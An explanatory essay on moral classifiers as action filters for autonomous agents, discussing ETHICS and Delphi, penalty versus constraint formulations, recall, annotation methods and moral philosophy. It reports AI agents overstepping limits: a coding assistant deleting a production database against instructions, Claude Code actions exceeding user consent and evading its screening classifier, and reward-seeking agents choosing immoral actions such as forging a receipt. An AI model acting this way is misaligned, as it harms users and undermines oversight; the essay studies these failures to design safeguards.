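# Moral classifiers as a source of constraints for autonomous agents

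## What a moral classifier is and how it could limit an agent

A moral classifier is a model that takes a short description of an act or situation and returns a moral label, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", or a score for how wrong the act is. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral behaviour into machines, and two projects shaped its present form. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios. In one part, the model must judge whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations.

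An autonomous agent chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A moral classifier only labels actions, but it could limit an agent by screening the agent's options before it chooses, so that it cannot take actions marked as wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* on agents that play text adventures. Claude Code, a commercial programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, already uses the same layout at scale. Its classifier screens commands before they run, but checks for danger and the user's consent rather than moral wrong.

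### The parts, and why anyone would want them

A moral classifier is trained on thousands of labelled scenarios, each usually a sentence or two with a verdict attached. For example, taking a penny found on the street would usually be labelled acceptable, while taking cash from a wallet found there would be labelled wrong. The trained model can then score a new sentence, for instance between 0 and 1, and any act that scores above a set threshold counts as wrong.

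An agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in a given state. Many agents in this literature rely on action values, also called Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total future reward from taking each action now. Reward is the number designers use to mark success. A trained agent mostly takes the action with the highest value, but when a classifier screens its actions, it takes the highest-valued one that the classifier has not marked as wrong.

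One reason to screen an agent's actions is that designers reward it for completing the task, and harm done along the way often leaves the reward unchanged or even raises it. Hendrycks and colleagues examined walkthroughs by human experts for 25 text adventure games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral. One scene gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, while another gives none for helping an old man. Old adventure games are an extreme case, and the percentage should not be applied to office software, but there too an agent can do a task without doing it decently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

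Written rules are the obvious alternative to a classifier. Engineers have built "shields", programs that monitor an agent's actions and correct any that would break a safety rule, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) notes that this approach relies on specifications in formal logic, which somebody has to write beforehand. That is feasible for "stay inside the boundary" but much harder for "do not take what is not yours", because the penny and the wallet need different verdicts. Hendrycks and colleagues argued when they introduced ETHICS that safety rules in the open world may have many exceptions or require interpretation. A classifier is attractive because it returns a verdict even on cases nobody thought to list.

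### One decision by an office agent

In this invented example, an office agent has to file a department's expense report by five o'clock, and its reward depends on filing a complete report on time. At half past four one receipt is missing, and Marta, the colleague who has it, is on leave. A language model inside the agent generates four possible actions. The agent has a value for each, and a small program turns each action into a first-person sentence for the classifier. (The Jiminy Cricket experiments did this even more simply, by putting "I" before the action and a full stop after it.) The threshold is 0.5, and all the numbers are made up.

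| Candidate action | Sentence given to the classifier | Action value | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a false receipt | I forge a receipt for the missing amount. | 9 | 0.94 | excluded |
| Look in Marta's mailbox | I search a colleague's mailbox for a receipt. | 8 | 0.62 | excluded |
| File with a note | I file the report and note that a receipt is missing. | 4 | 0.07 | allowed |
| Write to Marta and wait | I email a colleague on leave and wait for her answer. | 2 | 0.04 | allowed |

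Without the classifier the agent forges the receipt. With it, two actions remain, and the agent files the report with an honest note.

That outcome is desirable, but it depends on several things, starting with the labels. The 0.62 for the mailbox reflects how annotators judged similar scenes. If they pictured a colleague snooping, they marked the act as wrong, and that judgment does not fit if Marta's department shares a mailbox. ETHICS handles such ambiguity by assuming normal circumstances, so it labels "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter may be right to do it. ETHICS also excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed. Both choices make the training data cleaner but leave the classifier with little guidance on unusual or disputed cases.

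The score also depends on how the program words its description. If it had written "I create a receipt for the missing amount", which describes the same act, the score might be 0.2. Delphi judged killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "OK", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". A good classifier can therefore give the wrong verdict when the description omits the purpose. Sometimes wording changes the score even when the facts are the same. A model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained to rate how pleasant situations are gave 0.2 to a half-full cup and −1.7 to a half-empty one.

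Even with sound labels and a full description, the model can return a bad score, say 0.3 for forgery. The classifier makes a miss when it passes a wrong action as acceptable, and a false alarm when it marks an acceptable action as wrong. Recall is the share of wrong actions that it marks as wrong, so a recall of 90% means it misses one wrong action in ten.

A higher threshold causes more misses and fewer false alarms. At 0.7, the mailbox search would pass, which would be a miss if the search is wrong. At 0.05, the honest note would trigger a false alarm, and the agent would have to write to Marta and wait while the deadline passed.

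A classifier cannot add actions to the list of candidates. Phoning the finance office to ask for another day may have been the best thing to do, but it was not on the list. If the list had held only the forgery and the mailbox, none of the candidates would have been acceptable. Agents do face such situations. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their classifier with an oracle, which reads the correct labels from the game itself, the agent still committed a few immoral acts. They attributed these to situations that the underlying agent could not avoid.

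### Constraint and cost

An agent can treat a flagged action more or less strictly. A constraint excludes the action, as in the table, whatever reward it would bring. A penalty only makes the action less attractive, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

In practice the line between them is blurred, because a common way to exclude an action is to subtract a penalty from its value. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, f(a) for the classifier's score, τ for the threshold and γ for the penalty. The agent then chooses by

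Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

With γ = 3, the forgery's score drops from 9 to 6, which is still higher than the honest note's 4, so the agent forges. With γ = 10, it drops to −1 and the agent does not. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10 for their games, which they say "effectively bans" the flagged actions. But if forging scored 15 before the penalty, subtracting 10 would leave 5, and the agent would forge again. The penalty acts as a constraint only where it exceeds the gap between the best flagged action and the best unflagged one. If the classifier flags every candidate, subtracting the same number from each leaves their order unchanged, so the agent still takes the most rewarding flagged action. A real constraint would rule out every candidate, so the designer would have to provide another option, such as stopping to ask a person.

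Safe reinforcement learning trains agents under safety requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the prevalent approach as maximising expected total reward subject to safety constraints. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) gives a practical argument for using constraints, which is that penalties are hard to set. A penalty that is too small permits dangerous behaviour, and one that is too large can keep the agent from exploring enough to learn.

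*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) brings the two approaches closer together. It shows that some finite penalty is always enough to make the optimal behaviour safe, and that raising the penalty further does not harm optimality, although the minimum is often impossible to compute. But this result assumes that the penalty applies only to actual failures. A moral classifier also penalises good actions that it wrongly flags, so a larger penalty can do harm by driving the agent away from them.

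Moral constraints also differ from ordinary safety engineering because no instrument measures moral wrong, so the classifier's prediction has to stand in for a measurement. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) reports simulated control tasks in which a program could measure whether the agent had crossed a boundary. A layer that corrected the agent's actions prevented every violation, while penalties in the reward did not. The strictest setting in Claude Code, the "hard denies" that Anthropic introduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also relies on a classifier's prediction. The classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants that done must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. This is a full constraint, but only on the transfers that the classifier recognises.

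### What "reliable" has to mean

People usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on a test set, which is the share of items where its label agrees with the human one. Delphi reached 92.8% on examples that were not in its training data. Average accuracy is useful for comparing models, but it is the wrong measure for a classifier meant to limit an agent. That classifier needs to have few serious misses on the actions the agent actually considers.

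Accuracy and recall can differ widely. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A classifier that passes everything is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, prioritized recall for a similar reason when they built classifiers to steer game-playing agents. Unethical choices were the rarer class in their data, and an undetected one could lead to a violation. Their classifiers averaged 89.6% recall and 88.8% accuracy across attributes such as deception and killing.

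A classifier with a recall of about 90% is still likely to miss some wrong actions if an agent has many chances to take them. If an agent meets twenty tempting wrong actions and the classifier has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each, the chance that it misses at least one is about 88%. Assuming independence is a simplification, because misses tend to fall in particular kinds of case, and an agent that searches for high reward may come to favour those cases.

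Some misses are also more serious than others, but an accuracy figure counts passing a white lie and passing the destruction of a company's records as one error each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose twelve measures of agent reliability, leave safety out of their overall average for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a respectable average, so they treat any decline in safety separately, as a hard constraint.

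The remaining difficulty is that accuracy on labelled scenarios may not transfer to the situations and actions an agent meets. Accuracy can drop even between two test sets of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. It scored 90.4% on the normal test and 63.4% on a harder one, which they had filtered to remove superficial cues. Guessing gives 50%. Only a test on an agent's candidate actions can measure how accurately the model classifies them.

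*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares how language models judge a situation with how they choose when they are the ones acting. Each scenario has two versions. One tells the model that it is Dana, a release coordinator, and asks it to choose, while the other describes Dana in the third person and asks for a judgement. Both versions contain the same facts and are nearly the same length, so the facts can't explain a difference between the answers.

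The miss rate Anthropic measured for its screening classifier depended heavily on the choice of test actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A moral classifier would have the same difficulty with Marta's mailbox, where the correct verdict depends on whether she agreed.

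A later trial, which Anthropic published in August 2026 when it made the system the default, compared the classifier with people. Researchers inserted one plainly dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the classifier stopped 89%. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and the classifier is probably a better choice than a person who has to approve commands for hours. It still let through about one dangerous command in nine, which is a lot for a constraint that is meant to hold regardless of the reward for breaking it.

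## Deciding whether people's judgements can supply a constraint

In the office example, the agent could not search Marta's mailbox because annotators had marked similar scenes as wrong. Those labels record what people thought about descriptions of scenes. To turn them into a constraint on the agent, a designer has to assume that the annotators' opinions are a decent guide to what is wrong, that their verdicts on old scenes hold for similar new ones, and that the agent must avoid a wrong act no matter what it would gain. Each assumption could fail even if the other two held.

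### Rawls's procedure and Delphi's use of it

The philosopher John Rawls gave an influential argument for starting from people's judgements. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether any reasonable method could settle which of several competing interests should come first. He proposed looking for the rules behind people's moral judgements, just as the study of inductive logic looks for the rules behind their everyday judgements about evidence.

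Rawls counted only the judgements of competent judges. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence but must know how the world works and what the facts of the case are. The judge must also look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine each conflicting interest as if it were their own. Rawls deliberately avoided defining competence by a person's opinions. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges follow it, and that argument would be circular if judges counted as competent because they followed the principle.

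Rawls kept only "considered" judgements because fear and self-interest can distort even a competent person's verdict. Crowdsourced labels meet some of his conditions for a considered judgement much better than they meet others.

| Rawls's condition | How far a crowdsourced label meets it |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the verdict | Mostly, since the worker has no part in the scene |
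| The conflict of interests is real | Partly, since some scenes come from real accounts and others are invented |
| The judge has inquired into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a hearing | No, since the worker usually reads a sentence or two |
| The judge feels certain | Partly, where a dataset keeps to clear cases, as ETHICS does |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Partly, since agreement within one group of workers does not test this |
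| The judge does not consciously apply an ethical theory | Probably, for quick verdicts on everyday scenes |

The lack of inquiry matters most for an agent. The kind of judge Rawls described would ask whether Marta had agreed to the search before giving a verdict.

Rawls then wanted to draw principles from the considered judgements. A set of principles succeeds if a competent person who deliberately applied it to the same cases would reach the same verdict in each. One of his candidates was that nobody may deny one claim for the sake of another without good evidence that the first would seriously interfere with the second. He applied it to the Inquisition, which justified repressing heretics by claiming that their teaching led other people to damnation. No acceptable evidence supported that belief, so the repression was unjust by this principle.

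Matching existing verdicts was only one of Rawls's tests for a principle. A principle should also win acceptance in open discussion, help to settle cases that still divide people, and sometimes prevail over a judgement that conflicts with it. For example, Rawls observed that people often blame someone for traits that person would have had regardless of their choices. Many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it breaks a principle they accept.

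In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues present their system, Delphi, as a large-scale version of this procedure. They note that Rawls never carried it out, and argue that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it feasible. They prefer learning from cases to writing rules partly because rules can conflict. For example, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting loved ones when the truth would hurt them. They also want to keep their own values out of the system as far as possible, but concede that some value-laden choices were unavoidable.

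Delphi resembles Rawls's method in gathering people's judgements, but it leaves out the stage at which people examine the principles behind them. Rawls required those principles to be in ordinary language, so that an average competent person could understand and apply them. Delphi's trained network extends the judgements to new cases without stating any such principle, so people have no explicit rule to debate.

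### Letting principles correct the judgements

Rawls later gave that stage a larger role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he set out the method of reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person begins with judgements made in good conditions, looks for principles that fit them, and revises one or the other where they conflict until the two agree. A "narrow" equilibrium allows only small changes to the initial judgements. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may give up even firm convictions.

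Suppose annotators think it acceptable for an office agent to report a clerk's expenses fraud to the auditors, but wrong for it to report a manager's. A designer who compares these labels with the principle that rank makes no difference to fraud may decide that the labels about managers are mistaken. Ordinary training fits both groups of labels without making this comparison, so the classifier learns to label reporting a manager's fraud as wrong.

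This step would still be necessary if annotators were chosen more carefully. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out that screening out judgements based on bad information, faulty deduction or personal interest often still leaves many that contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not complete the process, and have experimented with a hybrid version that adds rules.

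Some critics of reflective equilibrium object that if the initial judgements have no credibility, making them coherent produces only a coherent fiction. Reflection may also fail to remove bias. The encyclopedia cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Defenders reply that a person who knows about such effects can allow for them.

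These objections weaken the case for treating any single set of judgements as final, but the judgements can still serve as evidence. In one approach the encyclopedia describes, a philosopher uses the public's judgements about particular cases and may reject them, though someone who kept rejecting them would not be using the method in earnest. A designer could likewise treat labels as evidence about where the limits should lie.

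### Treating opinion as a standard

The label "wrong" can be read descriptively, to mean that people like these annotators consider the act wrong, or prescriptively, to mean that nobody should do it. Jiang and colleagues intend the descriptive reading, and they released their collection of judgements without necessarily endorsing them as correct.

A test by Delphi's developers shows how easily claims about what is the case get mixed with claims about what should be. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements that each paired a human right with a social group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, most often when the group was socioeconomically disadvantaged, such as poor or homeless people. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. A designer who wants a constraint needs answers about what should be the case.

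Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system cannot be merely descriptive. In their view, calling an act wrong already says how the world ought to be, so a model that generates moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms whatever its developers intend. This claim is too broad, because a program that estimated what share of a population would condemn an act would be no more prescriptive than an opinion poll. But the objection applies once a developer connects the model to an agent, because the model's estimate then determines what the agent may do. The developer has in effect adopted the rule "exclude whatever these people would probably call wrong", and has to defend it.

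Talat and colleagues think averaging people's moral judgements is indefensible because it treats the average view as the correct one. They contrast moral opinion with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the truth. Anyone can check a guess by weighing the ox, but there is no equivalent way to check a moral judgement. The average can also reflect a majority's prejudice, and they give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share.

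The point about prejudice holds even if every moral question has a correct answer, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If 25 annotators judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice cuts each annotator's chance to 30%, the majority will be wrong just as often, and adding more annotators of the same kind will make a wrong majority even more likely.

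In an agent, prejudiced labels would cause both false alarms and misses. If an agent rents out flats, its classifier might mark "I rent the flat to a Roma family" as wrong, and this false alarm would make the agent discriminate. The classifier might also pass "I turn the family away because they are Roma", a miss that would allow the agent to discriminate.

Some negative labels do not concern morality. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk when allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. They also object that societies revise their moral views through debate, but people cannot contest an automated verdict. This is a serious problem for anyone whose request an agent refuses, although a developer could reduce it by publishing the constraints and hearing complaints.

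### Settling for a workable limit

One reply is that an agent needs a workable limit, and setting one does not require moral truth. An employer can forbid forged receipts without settling what makes forgery wrong, and so can a designer. Talat and colleagues themselves compare safety mechanisms to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. They use the comparison to argue for building protections directly, which is the better course for many risks. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll system cannot steal from it, however its classifier scores theft.

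Unlike a seat belt, some limits depend on distinctions such as whether a receipt is honest or forged. People's judgements are the obvious source for these distinctions. This reply is right up to a point, but it does not justify relying on a prejudiced letting agent's judgements, because a limit that keeps Roma families out of flats does not work for those families.

Wide agreement that some acts are gravely wrong is also evidence that they are. Rawls expected individual leanings to cancel out over many judges and cases, and Jiang and colleagues cite findings from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have important similarities. Slavery is the obvious counterexample, since it was widely accepted for centuries. But many of its defenders profited from it, and the people they enslaved had no say, so Rawls's conditions would have excluded much of that opinion. Agreement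 is better evidence when it includes the people a mistake would harm.

People have also agreed in condemning harmless things, such as homosexuality. A designer can partly guard against this by asking whom the act injures. Forgery and theft have clear victims, so labels against them are a sounder basis for a constraint than labels against acts that merely offend.

### When a feature changes sides

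Even if the labels are sound, the classifier has to extend them to acts that nobody has labelled, and moral particularism gives a reason to doubt that it can. Particularists hold that moral thought does not depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of the view, explains its central idea that a feature that counts against one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favour.

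Dancy's first example concerns belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy argues that moral reasons behave in the same way. Wiping someone's brow is usually considerate, and that makes it a better act, but the consideration shown in wiping a torturer's brow is no reason to do it.

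This is a problem for a classifier that relies on surface features. If most of its training scenes about other people's mail involve snooping, the word "mailbox" will tend to raise the score, even when Marta has asked a colleague to look for the receipt. There is evidence for this risk, since RoBERTa-large did much worse on ETHICS after Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out superficial cues.

Defenders of principles can respond by adding exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of changing "killing is wrong" to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Dancy replies that such additions have no obvious end. For example, a promise may give no reason to act if the promised act is immoral, or if somebody extracted the promise by force.

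That reply is a stronger objection to written rules than to learning from examples, since a dataset can include thousands of exceptions that nobody could fit into one principle. Dancy also accepts that people learn from cases. An experienced judge knows many ways in which cruelty can matter, much as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and" without one definition that covers them all. Delphi shows some of this flexibility. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying context, and whenever added context shifted people's judgement of a simple scene, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction.

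In that test, however, the relevant context was in the text. Dancy holds that an earlier case can show only that a feature might matter again, and that one has to examine the new case to see whether it does. A person who remembers that reading someone's mail was wrong last time can ask Marta what she wants, but a classifier that receives a single sentence has no way to get more information. Its training data therefore need pairs of scenes in which changing one fact reverses the verdict, and the agent's description has to include that fact.

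A milder form of particularism holds that some features vary in this way while others always count in the same direction. Cullity discusses this view in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*. If it is right, the designer's task would be easier, because they could build constraints around the fixed features. Dancy doubts that even cruelty is fixed, since he thinks a cruel response may occasionally be what the situation calls for.

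### Pro tanto wrongs and side constraints

Even a correct verdict of "wrong" doesn't settle whether the agent must never do the thing. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross described what he called prima facie duties, which include keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Many philosophers now call them pro tanto duties, from the Latin for "to that extent". On Ross's account, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Dancy gives the example of an unjust act that would save Holland from flooding. The injustice still counts against the act, but the act may be right overall.

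A side constraint, as Robert Nozick describes it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of the constraint itself. If killing an innocent person violates a side constraint, nobody may kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two.

A large penalty on killing does not produce the same result as a side constraint. If every killing counts as −1,000, whoever commits it, an agent that maximises the total will kill one person to prevent two killings, because −1,000 is higher than −2,000. Nozick left open whether an agent may violate a side constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

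Suppose the office agent has promised to send Marta some budget figures by noon, and annotators have labelled "I break a promise to a colleague" as wrong. What the agent should do depends on which kind of wrong the annotators meant.

| What the agent gains by breaking the promise | If promise-breaking is a pro tanto wrong | If it violates a side constraint |
|---|---|---|
| More reward from another task | Forbidden, unless that task matters more morally | Forbidden |
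| Time to call an ambulance for a visitor who has collapsed | Permitted, and probably required | Forbidden, unless the constraint has an exception for emergencies |
| Two other agents keep similar promises | Possibly permitted | Forbidden |

Annotators may label an act "wrong" even if they would allow it in unusual circumstances. ETHICS asks them to assume normal circumstances, in which people should keep their promises, so they would label breaking a promise as wrong. They would also label torture as wrong, and many of them would presumably refuse to allow it even to prevent more torture. A dataset that records only "wrong" for both acts loses this difference. Designers could recover some of it by also asking annotators whether the act would still be wrong if it saved a life or prevented two acts of the same kind.

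A pro tanto wrong can still justify a constraint on an agent, because reward carries no moral weight of its own. Extra points for another task do not release the agent from its promise to Marta, so it is reasonable to forbid the agent to break a promise for any amount of reward, even though moral reasons can sometimes justify breaking one. The rule fails when the reward represents something that matters morally. If the designer rewarded the agent highly for calling an ambulance, the rule would still make it finish Marta's figures first.

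## Collecting scenarios, training the classifier and reading its score

A moral classifier's judgments depend on who wrote the training scenarios, which question the annotators answered and which scenarios the developers discarded. ETHICS and Delphi are the two best-known projects of this kind, and both teams published enough detail to follow the work from the first scenario to the final score. The models they tested are now old, but anyone who builds a moral classifier still faces the same choices about data.

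### How scenes got into ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues divided their dataset into five parts, one for everyday moral intuition and four for ideas from moral philosophy.

| Part | What the model reads | What it must decide | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | A first-person account of an act | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it | 22,000 |
| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable | 27,000 |
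| Deontology | A request with an excuse for refusing it, or a role with a supposed duty | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable | 25,000 |
| Virtue ethics | A scene and a character trait | Whether the person in the scene shows the trait | 38,000 |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenes | Which is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs |

Only the first part is about whether an act is wrong, so a designer who wants to limit an agent would mostly use that one. About half of it consists of scenes of one or two sentences, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote in pairs. The two scenes in a pair use similar words, but the narrator does something clearly wrong in one and something not clearly wrong in the other. In a similar pair from the virtue part, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or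 presses the button that closes it. A model can't tell these scenes apart by topic, since both are about an elevator. Pairs like this partly answer Dancy, though an office agent would need pairs about mailboxes and receipts.

The label "not clearly wrong" covers kind acts, neutral acts and acts that some people would frown on. A low score from a model trained on these labels therefore means only that the act does not resemble the clearly wrong ones, not that people would approve of it.

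Five other workers then labelled each short scene, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. A panel this small often agrees by chance. If people in general are evenly split over a scene, at least four of five independent workers will still agree with probability 2 × (5 + 1)/32, or about 38%, and the label will be due to chance. (The figure would be about 19% if the four votes also had to match the label that the writer intended.) A scene on which nine people in ten agree is kept about 92% of the time. Evenly divided scenes were probably rare to begin with, since the researchers avoided asking for divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

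The longer scenes, up to six paragraphs long, come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The filter for these scenes was much stricter, requiring at least 100 votes per post, with at least 95% for the same verdict. The researchers counted votes by adding up users' approvals of comments that stated a verdict. Users usually see a comment before they approve it, so these votes are less independent than the workers' labels, and some of the agreement may come from people following an early popular comment.

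### Training a model and making the test harder

To train a classifier, developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and adjust it on the labelled scenes, a step called fine-tuning. The model turns each scene into a number z, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that number into a score p between 0 and 1. Training then reduces the average of a loss, which in the standard version is

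loss = −log p if the label is "wrong", and −log(1 − p) if it is "not wrong".

If a scene is labeled "wrong", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss doesn't depend on how bad the act is. If annotators labeled both a white lie and a murder "wrong", a model that scores each at 0.1 incurs the same loss for both.

The utilitarianism part has rankings instead of labels. The model assigns each scene a value U, and for a pair in which people find s₁ more pleasant than s₂, the loss is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)). Training raises U(s₁) relative to U(s₂) without setting a target for either value.

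Hendrycks and colleagues consider their ETHICS dataset large enough to test what a model already understands about ethics, but too small to teach it ethics well. A classifier fine-tuned on ETHICS alone would therefore depend heavily on what the base model learned from general text.

They also built two test sets. To find hard items and filter out superficial cues, they trained two small language models on four-fifths of the candidate scenes and measured the loss on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with other splits until every scene had a loss. The scenes with the highest losses became the Hard Test. A sample of the others, after a further check for agreement, became the normal test. But a mislabelled scene also produces a high loss, because a good model predicts the correct label instead, so the Hard Test can include labelling mistakes as well as difficult cases. These mistakes may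 explain part of the drop in scores from the normal test to the Hard Test.

The two strongest models of 2020 scored as follows, in per cent:

| Part | Guessing | RoBERTa-large, normal / hard | ALBERT-xxlarge, normal / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 50.0 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
| Justice | 6.3 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 8.2 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
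| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |

The table's rows are not directly comparable. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, a model earns credit only when it classifies a whole group of related items correctly, which is why guessing scores so low. If errors within a group were independent, RoBERTa-large's 60.3% on deontology would correspond to classifying about 88% of single items correctly, which is close to its score on commonsense morality despite the 30-point gap in the table.

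GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, was not fine-tuned and saw only a few examples in its prompt. It scored 73.3% on the normal commonsense test, behind RoBERTa-large, and 66.0% on the hard one, ahead of RoBERTa-large. A likely reason for this reversal is that the filter used smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and so selected scenes that this family of models gets wrong. The fine-tuned models' scores are all slightly inflated, because Hendrycks and colleagues tried several training settings for each model on the normal test set and reported the best result.

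### The Norm Bank and Delphi

Delphi's developers obtained far more data by combining four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank. Of its 1.7 million items, 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry and are based on rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Moral Stories adds 144,000 items from short narratives that contain a moral and an immoral action. Another 28,000 come from Social Bias Frames, which deals with offensive posts on social media, and 21,000 come from the short commonsense scenes in ETHICS.

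The total overstates how many separate judgements people made. Jiang and colleagues used templates to convert the material into questions and answers, and one judgement could yield several items. A partly automatic procedure turned the rule about feelings into its opposite, that protecting people's feelings is rude. Delphi had to answer the original with "yes, it is kind" and the reversal with "no, it is kind". This produced 478,000 yes-or-no items. Roughly 1.2 million more items describe an act and call for an open-ended verdict. The developers made these by combining acts with circumstances and intentions, rephrasing some as questions such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?", and varying the grammar and punctuation so that Delphi would cope with untidy input.

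The sources also overlap. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an early reply to the Delphi project, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that Moral Stories builds on Social Chemistry and that all the source datasets take at least some of their material from Reddit. The Norm Bank therefore gives a classifier many examples of the problems people post on internet forums, which mostly involve friends, partners and relatives, and probably fewer examples of matters such as expense reports.

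Delphi's base model was T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Its developers used a version called UNICORN, which had extra training on questions about everyday common sense, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen to the child. Delphi answers a free-form question with a class, which is positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the person), and a phrase such as "it's rude".

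### What the 92.8% measures

The 2025 journal article describes Delphi's best-known figure, 92.8%, in two ways. In the main text, it is the rate at which Delphi's answers match crowdworkers' labels on held-out items. The caption to the main results refers instead to human annotators who evaluated 1,000 sampled items, and in the human evaluation the article describes, three workers per item judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible. The second test is easier to pass, because someone may accept "it's rude" as plausible even if they would have written "it's fine" themselves. In both cases, the test items came from the same four datasets as the training items.

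Another result in the article makes the figure weaker evidence about rare wrongs. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, or fewer than 2,000 items. The full dataset, a thousand times larger, raised this to 93.2%. Either the base model already had most of the ability or most of the test items are easy, and probably both.

The test on 259 situations with added context was closer to what an agent needs. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match. For example, Delphi sensibly called it "rude" to mow the lawn late at night and "okay" to do so in the middle of nowhere, but it also called it "rude" to use a mower stolen from a neighbour. It was right to judge both the late-night mowing and the stolen mower negatively, but a designer could not use these identical verdicts to forbid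 theft while only discouraging noise.

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with general language models and concluded that such models need explicit moral training. GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the Norm Bank without examples and 82.8% with examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. GPT-3's gain of about 23 points suggests that much of the score depends on knowing what kind of answer the dataset expects, so GPT-4 would probably have done better with a few examples too. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so the comparison is too old to show that today's general models need explicit moral training.

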